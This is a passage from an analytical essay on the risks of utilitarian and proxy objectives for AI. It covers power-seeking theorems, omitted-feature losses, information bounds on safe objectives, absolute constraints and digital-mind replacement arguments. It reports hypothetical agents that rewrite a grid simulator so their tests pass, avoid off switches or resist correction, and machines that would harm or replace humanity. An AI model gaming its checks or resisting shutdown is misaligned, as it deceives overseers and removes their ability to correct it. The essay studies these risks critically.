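But the gain they expect comes only from their disagreement. Together they expect 54 units of utility from a cake that can provide at most 40, and the bet leaves them with 30. Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because people want the same policy for incompatible reasons. Some economists would respect a unanimous preference for a bet only if everyone would want it under at least one shared probability. The cake bet fails this test, because Alice would want it only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. A utilitarian who cares about what people actually get has good reason to apply the test, and to use fixed weights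 and the best available probabilities when a bet fails it.

Repeated observations make the problem worse. After three observations to which Alice gave 0.9 and Bob 0.1, her weight is 729 times his. Suppose two towns share a program that assigns doctors, and only the richer town can afford to monitor infections. The richer town will predict outbreaks better, and each time it predicts correctly, the program will move doctors away from the poorer town, even though the patients there are no less ill. Many of those patients, such as children, will never have agreed to any bet.

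The losing side may also stop honoring the agreement. Critch wanted to make shared AI systems attractive to countries that might otherwise race to build their own, and a policy that gives each side more by its own estimate does that. But Critch notes that such contracts work only if the principals still uphold them after their implicit bets have been settled. A country whose weight had fallen to 1/730 would have little reason to uphold the contract.

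### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Difficulties remain even when the probabilities are agreed. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values every happy day equally, without limit, so he calculates an expected gain of 100 happy days in exchange for one and hands over the wallet.

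Pascal could say that larger promises are less credible, as he does earlier in the story when the mugger offers him 20,000 livres. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be worth much, but he would need a reason to believe this for promises of every size. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities. The advice seems sensible, but a larger offer can make up for the allowance if some chance remains that the offer is real. Dismissing magic isn't enough either, because *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a similar mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

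The same problem arises without a mugger. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with probability 0.999, then for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

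Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three uncomfortable implications. On a timid theory, there is some slight drop in the chance of winning that no larger prize can make up for. On a reckless theory, any sure good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. On the third kind of theory, each option in a series can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Utilitarianism combined with expected value is reckless. Helping *n* people equally is *n* times as valuable as helping one, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of a benefit is better than a certain benefit less than a trillionth as large.

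A designer could make a machine timid by putting an upper limit on its utilities. Suppose it gives a world with *N* good lives a utility of *N*/(*N* + 100), which never reaches 1, and must choose between adding 50 good lives for certain and a 50% chance of adding 120. If there are no other lives, the sure option scores 0.333 and the gamble 0.273. If 1,000 people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, the sure option scores 0.9130 and the gamble 0.9136, so the machine would need to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. Wilkinson makes this objection to every view that avoids what he calls fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness. The limit must also be fairly low to prevent recklessness. A machine that counted lives equally up to a trillion would still prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people to saving 999 for certain.

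Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities, but the result then depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. For example, ten happy years may be likely when counted as a single outcome, even though each specific way of living them is extremely unlikely. The approach also fails when many people each face a small risk. If a program ignored a one-in-two-million risk of death for each of 100 million patients, it would ignore about 50 deaths.

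Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He accepts that the research is better even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, though he finds this as counterintuitive as anyone does. He argues that people who reject fanaticism must accept either that the ranking of two gambles can change when all the values at stake are multiplied by the same number, or that a tiny change in probability can outweigh almost any change in value. He distrusts intuition here because people handle small probabilities badly in other cases.

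Wilkinson answers the objection that such gambles never succeed in a single lifetime by saying that many people make moral choices and that, with enough repetitions, even fanatical gambles succeed. But even a billion copies of an AI system, each making a billion such choices, would have a total chance of success of about 1 in 10⁸², and if the estimate behind the gamble were wrong, every copy would repeat the mistake. Wilkinson also suggests that the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but that is a lot to rely on when taking the gamble means that someone will certainly die.

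Fanaticism also covers disasters. As *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes the view, for any bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatical machine could therefore let a ward of patients die to reduce such a chance very slightly. The Egyptian example shows that a timid machine can be irrational. But anyone who can describe a large enough prize or threat could steer a reckless one, so timidity seems the safer fault for a machine that takes requests from strangers.

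### Effects nobody can foresee

The expected values so far include only effects that someone thought of. James Lenman objected in 2000 that we are almost entirely clueless about the consequences of what we do, so consequentialism can't tell us which acts are right. Greaves illustrates the worry with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, so some of them conceive a different child that day, and those children's lives have effects for thousands of years.

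The number of people touched by these effects grows with each generation, so the effects don't fade over time. We can't expect them to cancel out either. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will be about 80 points away from zero on average, which could easily be more than the benefit to the old lady. Greaves therefore accepts that we can hardly ever be much more than 50 percent confident that one act is objectively better than another.

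Judging acts by their expected value works better. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past her. If these two possibilities are equally probable, they cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because it benefits her.

Lenman rejected this reasoning because it assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. That principle contradicts itself if applied without limits. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of the next book off a shelf could give "red" a probability of 1/2, if the options are "red" and "not red", or 1/10, if red is one of ten colours. Greaves replied that the principle should be restricted rather than abandoned, since medical researchers rely on something like it whenever they start from a neutral prior.

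Greaves thinks other cases are much harder. Bednets save children from malaria, and charity evaluators count the years of life those children gain. But the surviving children also affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes.

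The distinction matters for AI systems because they act on a large scale. One person's choice of route home has no predictable effect on the birth rate, but a program that advises a hundred million people on contraception, housing and work may well have one, though demographers dispute its direction.

Greaves considers representing such uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose a net gives a child benefits worth 60 points, and its further effects are worth either +100 or −100. If the evidence allows any probability of the bad outcome from 0.3 to 0.9, the net's expected value ranges from 100 down to −20. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so the machine may either buy the net or not. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set, so buying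 the net and not buying it are both forbidden. The machine could ask a human, as Eckersley suggests for other hard cases, but no human knows the answer either.

Greaves allows that the right response may be to settle on one probability and maximize expected value. A program that did this would buy the net if it put the chance of harm at 79 percent and refuse to buy it if it put the chance at 81 percent, and nobody could say which figure was better.

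## Proofs and models of danger from an imperfect objective

After settling on a theory of welfare and a source of probabilities, a designer would still have to write an objective that a machine could use, and that objective would almost certainly differ a little from what the designer meant. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI system misaligned when its reward function differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Nearly every real system is misaligned by that definition, so the important question is how much harm a small error does.

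Several researchers argue that an error in an AI system's objective does the most harm when the objective scores only outcomes. The system may then use any means to produce the result, and the more capable it is, the more means it can find that its designers never thought to rule out. Having to follow a familiar procedure would keep its behavior close to what people have seen before.

### Power as a means to most goals

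In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals. He assumed that such systems would act roughly as expected-utility maximizers, an assumption Thornley and Bales have since disputed. Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012. He claimed that intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably share some intermediate aims, because those aims improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. In an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, turns the whole planet into computers to help it do so.

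Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom offered a proof. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim for simple environments. Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or carry on and settle in one of three rooms, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four endings, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the robot does best by avoiding the switch. The proof takes any reward function that favours being switched off and swaps that ending's reward with the first room's, which produces a reward function that favours the room. The same swap works for each of the other two rooms, so more reward functions favour avoiding the switch than being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of endings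 by staying alive and only one by dying at once, so most reward functions favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's own score.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as the reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in one place can expect a reward of 1/2, while one that can choose between two places can expect 2/3.

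The theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and an agent that finds the best policy exactly. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, which irregular environments may not provide. But the most questionable assumption is that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Designers choose reward functions deliberately, and someone who wants an obedient robot will look for one of the 6. Turner and colleagues accept this but reply that such a reward function may be hard to specify. Total welfare seems unlikely to be one of the 6, because a machine that can do good can usually do more if it stays on.

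An agent can also have power in this sense without harming anyone. The same results suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it would remove options. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents which care enough about the future will accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

Later work relaxes the requirement of exact optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The results hold because changing the rule's settings would redirect it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that, insofar as trained systems optimize the reward they were trained on, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward. The mathematics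 doesn't establish how far they do optimize it, which depends on training.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

We learn little about a nearly correct objective by counting reward functions. Stuart Russell gave a more relevant warning, that a system optimizing some of the variables people care about will often push the others to extreme values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this happens and how bad it gets.

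In one of their examples, a company cares about four features of its recommendation system: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The company's utility is the sum of their four values. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. The company tells the system to maximize only the first two features, because they are easier to measure. The starting values below are invented.

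| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

At first the system makes things better, because revenue and engagement are scarce and giving up a little diversity increases both a lot. After the halfway point, the loss of diversity does more harm than the added revenue and engagement do good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system converges, every feature omitted from its objective ends up at its minimum. If any diversity were left, the system could give up a bit more of it to gain revenue.

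The company ends up only about two points worse off than it started, because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. To show that losses can be arbitrarily large, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. Human health and a breathable atmosphere plausibly meet the second condition, though a playlist probably doesn't.

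They also assume that the objective never changes. If the company could replace the objective partway through, it could stop at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who updates the objective regularly, each time naming the features that matter most then, can get steady improvement. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react, doesn't waste resources, and doesn't interfere with the updates. Another solution is to forbid the system to change any feature that the objective omits, but that is hard to do without a list of those features.

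### Useless agents and misdirected ones

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most direct case against scoring outcomes alone. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if its reward depends only on the outcome, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people do. Neither kind of objective is a moral theory. Total welfare and a count of paperclips are both consequentialist objectives in this sense, and a system trained to imitate burglars would have a deontological one.

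In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer gives the agent a proxy objective in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy that scores highest on the proxy. They compare two ways this could go wrong.

An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes will act more or less at random. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over. The "contemporary value" is the average result of the best uninformed policy, and it roughly represents how things stood before anyone deployed the AI.

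An agent that understands the world perfectly but has an arbitrary objective is much more dangerous. If a superintelligent robot tried to maximize the output of an untrained network that scores camera images, it would rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, and the result might be unlike anything we know. The "primordial value" is the average result for the best such arbitrary objective. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero, on a scale where the designer's best outcomes score 1. The designer sets a safety threshold between the two values and counts any performance below it as catastrophic.

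Marklund and colleagues illustrate the gap with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to reduce outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid now risks a catastrophic blackout, whereas an agent that did nothing would have left it as it was. They compare this behavior to recent reports of agents that altered tests to improve their benchmark scores. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

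### How much information a safe objective must carry

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences if average performance is to reach the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *d*(*V*, *b*)

Here *V* is the safety threshold. The baseline *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. Attainability, *p*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. The function *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much information it takes to raise a success rate from *b* to *V*:

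*d*(*V*, *b*) = *V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, *d* is 4.48 − 0.50, or about 3.98 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the minimum is 3.98 million bits, or about half a megabyte.

A simplified case from the paper shows where the two factors come from. Every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and one in a thousand is safe.

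1. Only one outcome in a million is attainable in the environment that the agent will face, and the designer doesn't know which ones when writing the objective. We can picture the outcomes as sorted at random into a million groups, of which one will turn out to be attainable.
2. Whichever group that is, the agent will bring about the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. To be safe half the time, the proxy must have a safe outcome at the top of about half of the million groups.
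3. An outcome picked without any information is safe one time in a thousand. Making it safe every time would take about 10 bits, and making it safe half the time takes about 4.
4. Whether an outcome in one group is safe reveals nothing about the other groups, so the designer has to supply this information separately for each. The total is a million times 4 bits.

The objective therefore works like a very large contingency plan, most of which the agent will never use. The theorem's upper bound on average performance also falls gradually as information decreases. With half as much information, the bound is about 0.29, which is below the threshold but far above the baseline.

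### What makes the requirement prohibitive

Half a megabyte is smaller than many phone photographs, and developers train language models on vastly more text than that. The conclusion that a safe objective is out of reach therefore depends on the numbers one puts into the theorem and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

| Baseline | Attainability | Bits per group | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
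| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 4 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 4 | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 14 | 1.7 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2^(16 trillion) | 1 in a million | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes |

The last row is close to the case Marklund and colleagues consider. An outcome for the coding agent is a full record of future requests, data and logs, which they suggest might take terabytes to specify. They then multiply this by the millions or billions of outcomes that the contingency plan would need to cover.

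But the information needed to find a safe record depends on how rare safe records are, not on how long each record is. If half of all possible records were safe, one bit would be enough to pick one out, however long the records were. The amount needed reaches a terabyte per group only if safe records are so rare that hardly any arbitrary goal would lead to one. They may be that rare, since almost every random string of characters is gibberish that doesn't describe a working grid. But a fairly short rule can exclude gibberish, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

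### Whether outcomes resemble one another

The main theorem assumes independence, meaning that an agent that learns it is bad to poison one reservoir learns nothing about poisoning another. Marklund and colleagues recognize this as a limitation and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into known clusters, and the agent can generalize perfectly within a cluster but not at all between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance that the agent can reach any outcome in a given cluster.

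They argue that this would hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. In the extreme case where this always holds, a cluster is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound doesn't change. But suppose each cluster contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and the minimum drops from 4 million bits to about 6. The real minimum is presumably somewhere in between, but the theorem doesn't determine where. "The grid works and nobody gets hurt" describes a great many outcomes, some of which an agent could reach in almost any environment. However, the second theorem assumes that the agent knows which outcomes belong together by the designer's standards, and teaching it this may be most of the problem.

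The theorems also assume that the outcomes an agent can attain are unrelated to what the designer wants. In a world close to the present one, they are probably related, because people have spent centuries building hospitals, dams and farms to make good outcomes easier to reach. This is less reassuring about an agent powerful enough to change the world drastically.

### Fixed objectives and exact maximization

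The designer in this model has to cover a million possible situations because the objective never changes once the agent starts work. If the designer could wait until the agent had found out which group of outcomes was attainable, then in the simplified case about 10 bits of information would be enough to pick a safe outcome from that group. If the designer could only approve or reject random proposals from the agent, it would take about a thousand on average to find a safe one. That is tedious, but far more manageable than writing half a megabyte of instructions in advance.

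Marklund and colleagues propose learning preferences during use. The designer could give feedback as the agent works, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and look for evidence of people's wishes in its surroundings. This resembles the assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. However, people's feedback can be wrong. In the grid example, a manager who saw fewer outages and clean test results might well approve. This approach also works only if the agent allows corrections, and Turner and colleagues' results suggest that an agent that maximizes its current objective often would not.

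The theorem requires the agent to know exactly how its environment works and to find the best policy for its objective, which no real system can do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out that even an agent that could perfectly predict every action's outcome might not be able to work out quickly which outcome is best. Many current systems also stop learning before deployment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are not explicitly optimizing an objective while in use, and leave open whether they behave as if they were. This weakens their claim that their results apply to any objective that present-day industrial methods produce.

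### Limited capability

An agent can do damage without maximizing exactly, and one that optimizes only gently can do some good. Marklund and colleagues show this with an agent that starts out equally likely to choose any of the best uninformed policies, then shifts its choices towards those that score well on the proxy. The agent picks each policy with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of λ times the policy's proxy score, so a larger λ makes the shift stronger.

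In an invented example, a coding agent has 1,000 policies. The proxy score equals the true value for 999 of them, which is 0.4 for 500 policies and 0.8 for the other 499. The last policy is a trick that scores 2 on the proxy but has a true value of 0.

| λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 (no optimization) | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

At 2, the agent favours the good policies and rarely uses the trick. At 10, it uses the trick more than 99 percent of the time, although the proxy is wrong about only one policy in a thousand.

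Marklund and colleagues prove in their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive λ will give better results than the uninformed policies, as long as those policies are not all equally good. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training or stop that training early.

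The theorem shows only that some improvement is possible, and it may be tiny. The proof also uses a convenient proxy, the true reward plus random noise unrelated to it. Real proxies tend to err in a consistent direction because they omit whatever is hard to measure. The theorem also gives no method for finding a safe λ. Finding one would require knowing the true value of what the agent does, and a developer who could measure that would not need a proxy.

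Limiting an agent's capability also gives up some of the benefits. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour is less likely to find it.

### Whether a deontological design would be safer

None of these theorems proves that scoring outcomes is more dangerous than the alternatives, because none gives a comparable bound for objectives that score actions. Imitating people does seem safer, since the system mostly does what people already do. But an objective that scores actions can also go wrong if the system plans ahead to maximize its total score. For example, a system that earned a point for every promise it kept would have a reason to make millions of trivial promises.

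In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), D'Alessandro accepts that deontology looks safer than consequentialism, which in its standard forms recommends dangerous acts whenever they maximize expected utility. But he argues that even a machine with a respectable deontological theory could threaten human survival.

Many deontologists today hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Having a child causes someone to exist who will experience both pain and pleasure. If causing pain counts as harming, and the pleasures don't vastly outweigh the pains, this view implies that having children is wrong. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill give a related argument, which starts from the fact that everyday acts slightly change who is conceived, and so help cause all the harms in those people's lives. The conclusion is that one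 should do as little as possible.

A machine that accepted this might do nothing, and its owners would replace it. But D'Alessandro imagines one that expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to create enormous numbers of new beings, perhaps by settling other galaxies. If its duty is to minimize the wrongs it will ever commit, it might disable 10 billion people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ later. If it must also commit no wrongs along the way, it might instead try, perhaps very persuasively, to convince humanity to stop having children.

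Contractualism, which holds that acts are wrong if they break principles nobody could reasonably reject, may not prevent this either. Nobody consents to being born, and a machine certain of its principles might dismiss human objections as unreasonable. Other deontologists deny that numbers count at all. Under one version of their view, a weighted coin toss would decide between human extinction and the death of half the population, giving extinction a one-in-three chance.

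The first of these scenarios needs a long chain of premises, and most people would give up one of them before accepting the conclusion. D'Alessandro replies that we can't rely on a machine to do the same. The most violent version also requires the machine to turn a duty into a quantity, its total wrongdoing, and plan how to minimize it. In that respect the machine resembles the outcome-driven agents it was supposed to replace. The coin toss is a better example of a danger peculiar to deontology, because the machine isn't maximizing anything and doesn't treat extinction as worse than a smaller disaster.

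### Absolute constraints

One remedy is to add a few absolute prohibitions, such as never killing people, to the machine's objective. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, defends this as a safeguard against errors in the rest of the objective. Suppose there is one chance in a million that we would really want a machine to kill millions of people, and one in a hundred that a flaw would make it try to when we don't want it to. If it tries, a flaw is 10,000 times as likely to be the reason as our really wanting it. Stopping the machine is therefore almost certainly right, even if such an act could be justified in principle.

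Barrington adds that prohibitions would keep a machine from trying disastrous acts to learn from them, and from replacing humanity with happier beings. Prohibitions could also help people stay in control. Earlier proposals tried to make a machine exactly indifferent to whether anyone pressed its off switch, which is very hard to achieve. A machine with a duty not to interfere with the switch could prefer to stay on and still let people press it.

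D'Alessandro objects that nearly every act carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine that refused all such risks could do nothing. If it accepted risks below some limit, it would have no way to choose between two acts that were both above it, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other everyone. Barrington's rule deals with both cases. The machine multiplies the seriousness of each violation by its probability, rounds the result, and compares acts by expected value only when the rounded results are equal. Suppose each killing counts as −1 and the machine rounds to the nearest 0.1:

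- A 1 percent risk of killing one person comes to −0.01, which rounds to 0, so a large enough benefit can justify it.
- A 1 percent risk of killing a thousand people comes to −10, and no benefit can justify it if a harmless option is available.
- If the machine must choose between a thousand deaths and eight billion, it chooses the thousand.

The size of the rounding unit is still rather arbitrary. A hundred acts, each with a 1 percent risk of killing someone, would all be allowed, although together they have a 63 percent chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the machine uses up its allowance of risk. If the software runs as millions of copies, someone would have to track their combined risk.

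The rule also violates the Independence axiom. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise it will only frighten her. Under the rule, the 1 percent risk rounds to zero, so Ronnie should fire. But if he knew whether the next chamber was loaded, he should not fire in either case, because he would either certainly kill her or frighten her for nothing. Barrington replies that violating the axiom is not a defect in an agent that judges acts by more than their outcomes. Training would not necessarily remove the constraint either, since developers could punish the machine for taking a forbidden risk even when it paid off.

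Barrington also proposes dividing the machine into a maximizer, which suggests actions, and a separately trained vetoer, which refuses any with an unacceptable risk. The maximizer would still search for high-scoring plans, so it could find harmful ones that the vetoer wasn't trained to refuse. A ban on killing, for instance, might leave it free to make people so miserable that they killed themselves. If every possible catastrophe needed its own prohibition, writing them all would be as hopeless as writing Marklund and colleagues' contingency plan. Constraints have an advantage only if most catastrophes share a feature that a short rule can describe, such as a large number of deaths.

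## Thought experiments about a correctly specified utilitarian AI

Even if a designer avoided all these errors and built a machine that pursued exactly total welfare, and did so well, the machine might still do something most people would consider a catastrophe. According to one well-known argument, it would replace humanity with beings that get more welfare from the same resources.

### Utility monsters

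Robert Nozick described the original utility monster in 1974, a being that gains far more from whatever other people give up than they lose. In the clinic example, suppose a new patient gains 100 points from every hour of the nurse's time and never has enough. All ten hours would give Ada only 50 points, so a utilitarian nurse would give the new patient every hour this week and every week after. Nozick objected that utilitarianism seems to demand everyone's sacrifice "in the monster's maw".

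No human is like this, because people get bored, tired and full, so the tenth hour of attention helps them less than the first. Derek Parfit accepted that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine. But he pointed out that the objection works without one, because a large enough population of ordinary beings has the same effect on the total.

### Digital super-beneficiaries

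Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that software could make both kinds of case real. They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. They use the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and list nine ways digital minds could become one.

Digital minds could take fewer resources to create and sustain than humans. People can copy software in moments, and it needs no housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people. But running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so a designer could get about as much extra life by running a second copy.

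Engineered minds could also have better lives than humans. Humans evolved boredom and tolerance, which weaken repeated pleasures, and a designer could leave these out. Natural selection may also have favored pains more intense than pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineered mind might have pleasures as intense as the worst human suffering.

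The argument doesn't depend on hedonism. On a preference account, a designer could make minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already true. On an objective-list account, digital minds could have deeper friendships, more knowledge and a cleaner moral record than any human.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate a single being that outweighs humans with many beings that together outweigh them. The distinction makes no difference to a utilitarian, who adds up the welfare either way, but it matters to anyone who thinks many small claims can't add up to outweigh one person's life.

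### The argument for replacement

The argument needs six premises:

1. An outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, whoever has that welfare and whatever they are made of.
2. Some digital minds would have welfare.
3. Some of them would get more welfare from any given resources than humans could, however many such minds already existed.
4. Resources are limited, so anything that supports a human could support these minds instead.
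5. Humans are no longer useful to them.
6. The machine can move the resources, and it does whatever produces the most total welfare.

The first five premises imply that every unit of resources does more good when it goes to digital minds, so the best outcome contains no humans. The sixth implies that the machine will bring about that outcome. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or wishing anyone harm. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this outcome follows from a "simple utilitarian perspective", but they don't recommend it.

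The replacements might not resemble people. Suppose the machine has eight units of hardware, and a mind running on one unit has a welfare of 1. If doubling a mind's hardware multiplies its welfare by 1.5, one mind using all eight units has a welfare of about 3.4, while eight one-unit minds have a total of 8. If doubling multiplies welfare by 3, the single large mind has a welfare of 27. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. They add that much of the human brain seems to contribute little to awareness, since blind people are no less aware than people with sharp sight.

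A hedonistic utilitarian AI would look for the arrangement of matter that feels the most pleasure per unit of energy, then make as much of it as possible. Writers on AI sometimes call this hypothetical material hedonium. Hedonium would not need relationships, activities or memories. An objective-list theorist can object that a world filled with it lacks almost everything worthwhile, but this objection does not apply to a world of digital minds that have friends and achievements.

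Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't fully remove the difficulty either. Suppose a government divides a trillion dollars a year equally among 100 million people, who get $10,000 each. If 10 billion digital minds gain the same right to the payment, everyone gets about $99, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not a human. With equal votes, the digital minds would also control the budget. To prevent this, people would have to restrict the copying of digital minds or give beings of equal moral status unequal treatment. Shulman and Bostrom warn that earlier arguments for privileging one's own group have a bad history.

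### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Humans could still do well under this split, because digital minds could make the total enormous. The following table assumes that total resources grow to a billion times what humanity uses today.

| Policy | Resources for humans (today = 1) | Welfare of digital minds, as a share of the maximum |
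|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 1,000,000,000 | 0% |
| Everything to digital minds | 0 | 100% |
| Compromise | 100,000 | 99.99% |

If the human population stayed the same, each person would have on average 100,000 times as much as now. Humans would have more than they do today as long as the total grew more than 10,000-fold.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that people might find the compromise at least 90 percent as desirable as keeping everything. The estimate depends on how quickly people run out of uses for wealth. If a thousandfold increase gave them nearly everything they could want, they would lose almost nothing by agreeing. But if every tenfold increase added the same amount of welfare, keeping everything would bring nine such gains and the compromise only five, or 56 percent as much. On that assumption, total wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰ for the compromise to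 reach 90 percent.

A strict maximizer would still refuse the compromise, which it ranks 0.01 percent below giving everything to digital minds. In the table, that 0.01 percent is 100,000 times all the resources humanity now uses. Shulman and Bostrom support the compromise for reasons outside the simple theory. They want to hedge against moral error, respect the range of moral views, and allow for bargaining between parties who could otherwise fight.

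The arrangement also has to last. Once digital minds outnumber humans and think faster, they could take the 0.01 percent left to humans whenever they liked. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to do the same. These minds would have to care about keeping the agreement even when breaking it would increase total welfare, so they could not be simple utilitarians.

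### *Suicidal Compassion*

A widely discussed worry about utilitarianism is that people who believe in it may be building AI systems. *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, makes this case. AI Frontiers' author page for Dan Hendrycks credits the essay to him. He is the publication's editor-in-chief and directs the Center for AI Safety, which funds the publication.

The claim about the theory is the argument above, with the addition that utilitarians could endanger humanity without wanting it to die out. Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control of AI. Some utilitarians might think this locks in worse decisions and loses a vast amount of future welfare, and might release AI systems capable of taking over. If they valued a blissful digital future at a million times a human-run one, even a 0.1 percent chance of it would be worth a thousand times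 as much to them as the certainty of human control. As with Pascal's mugger, this result depends mostly on the size of the prize.

The claims about AI companies need evidence other than thought experiments. Hendrycks says that a large fraction of the people who develop AI hold or lean towards utilitarian views. The figures he cites are estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch. Critch estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior and will make the universe better, and that about 5 percent accept extinction because they believe AI will be fitter to survive.

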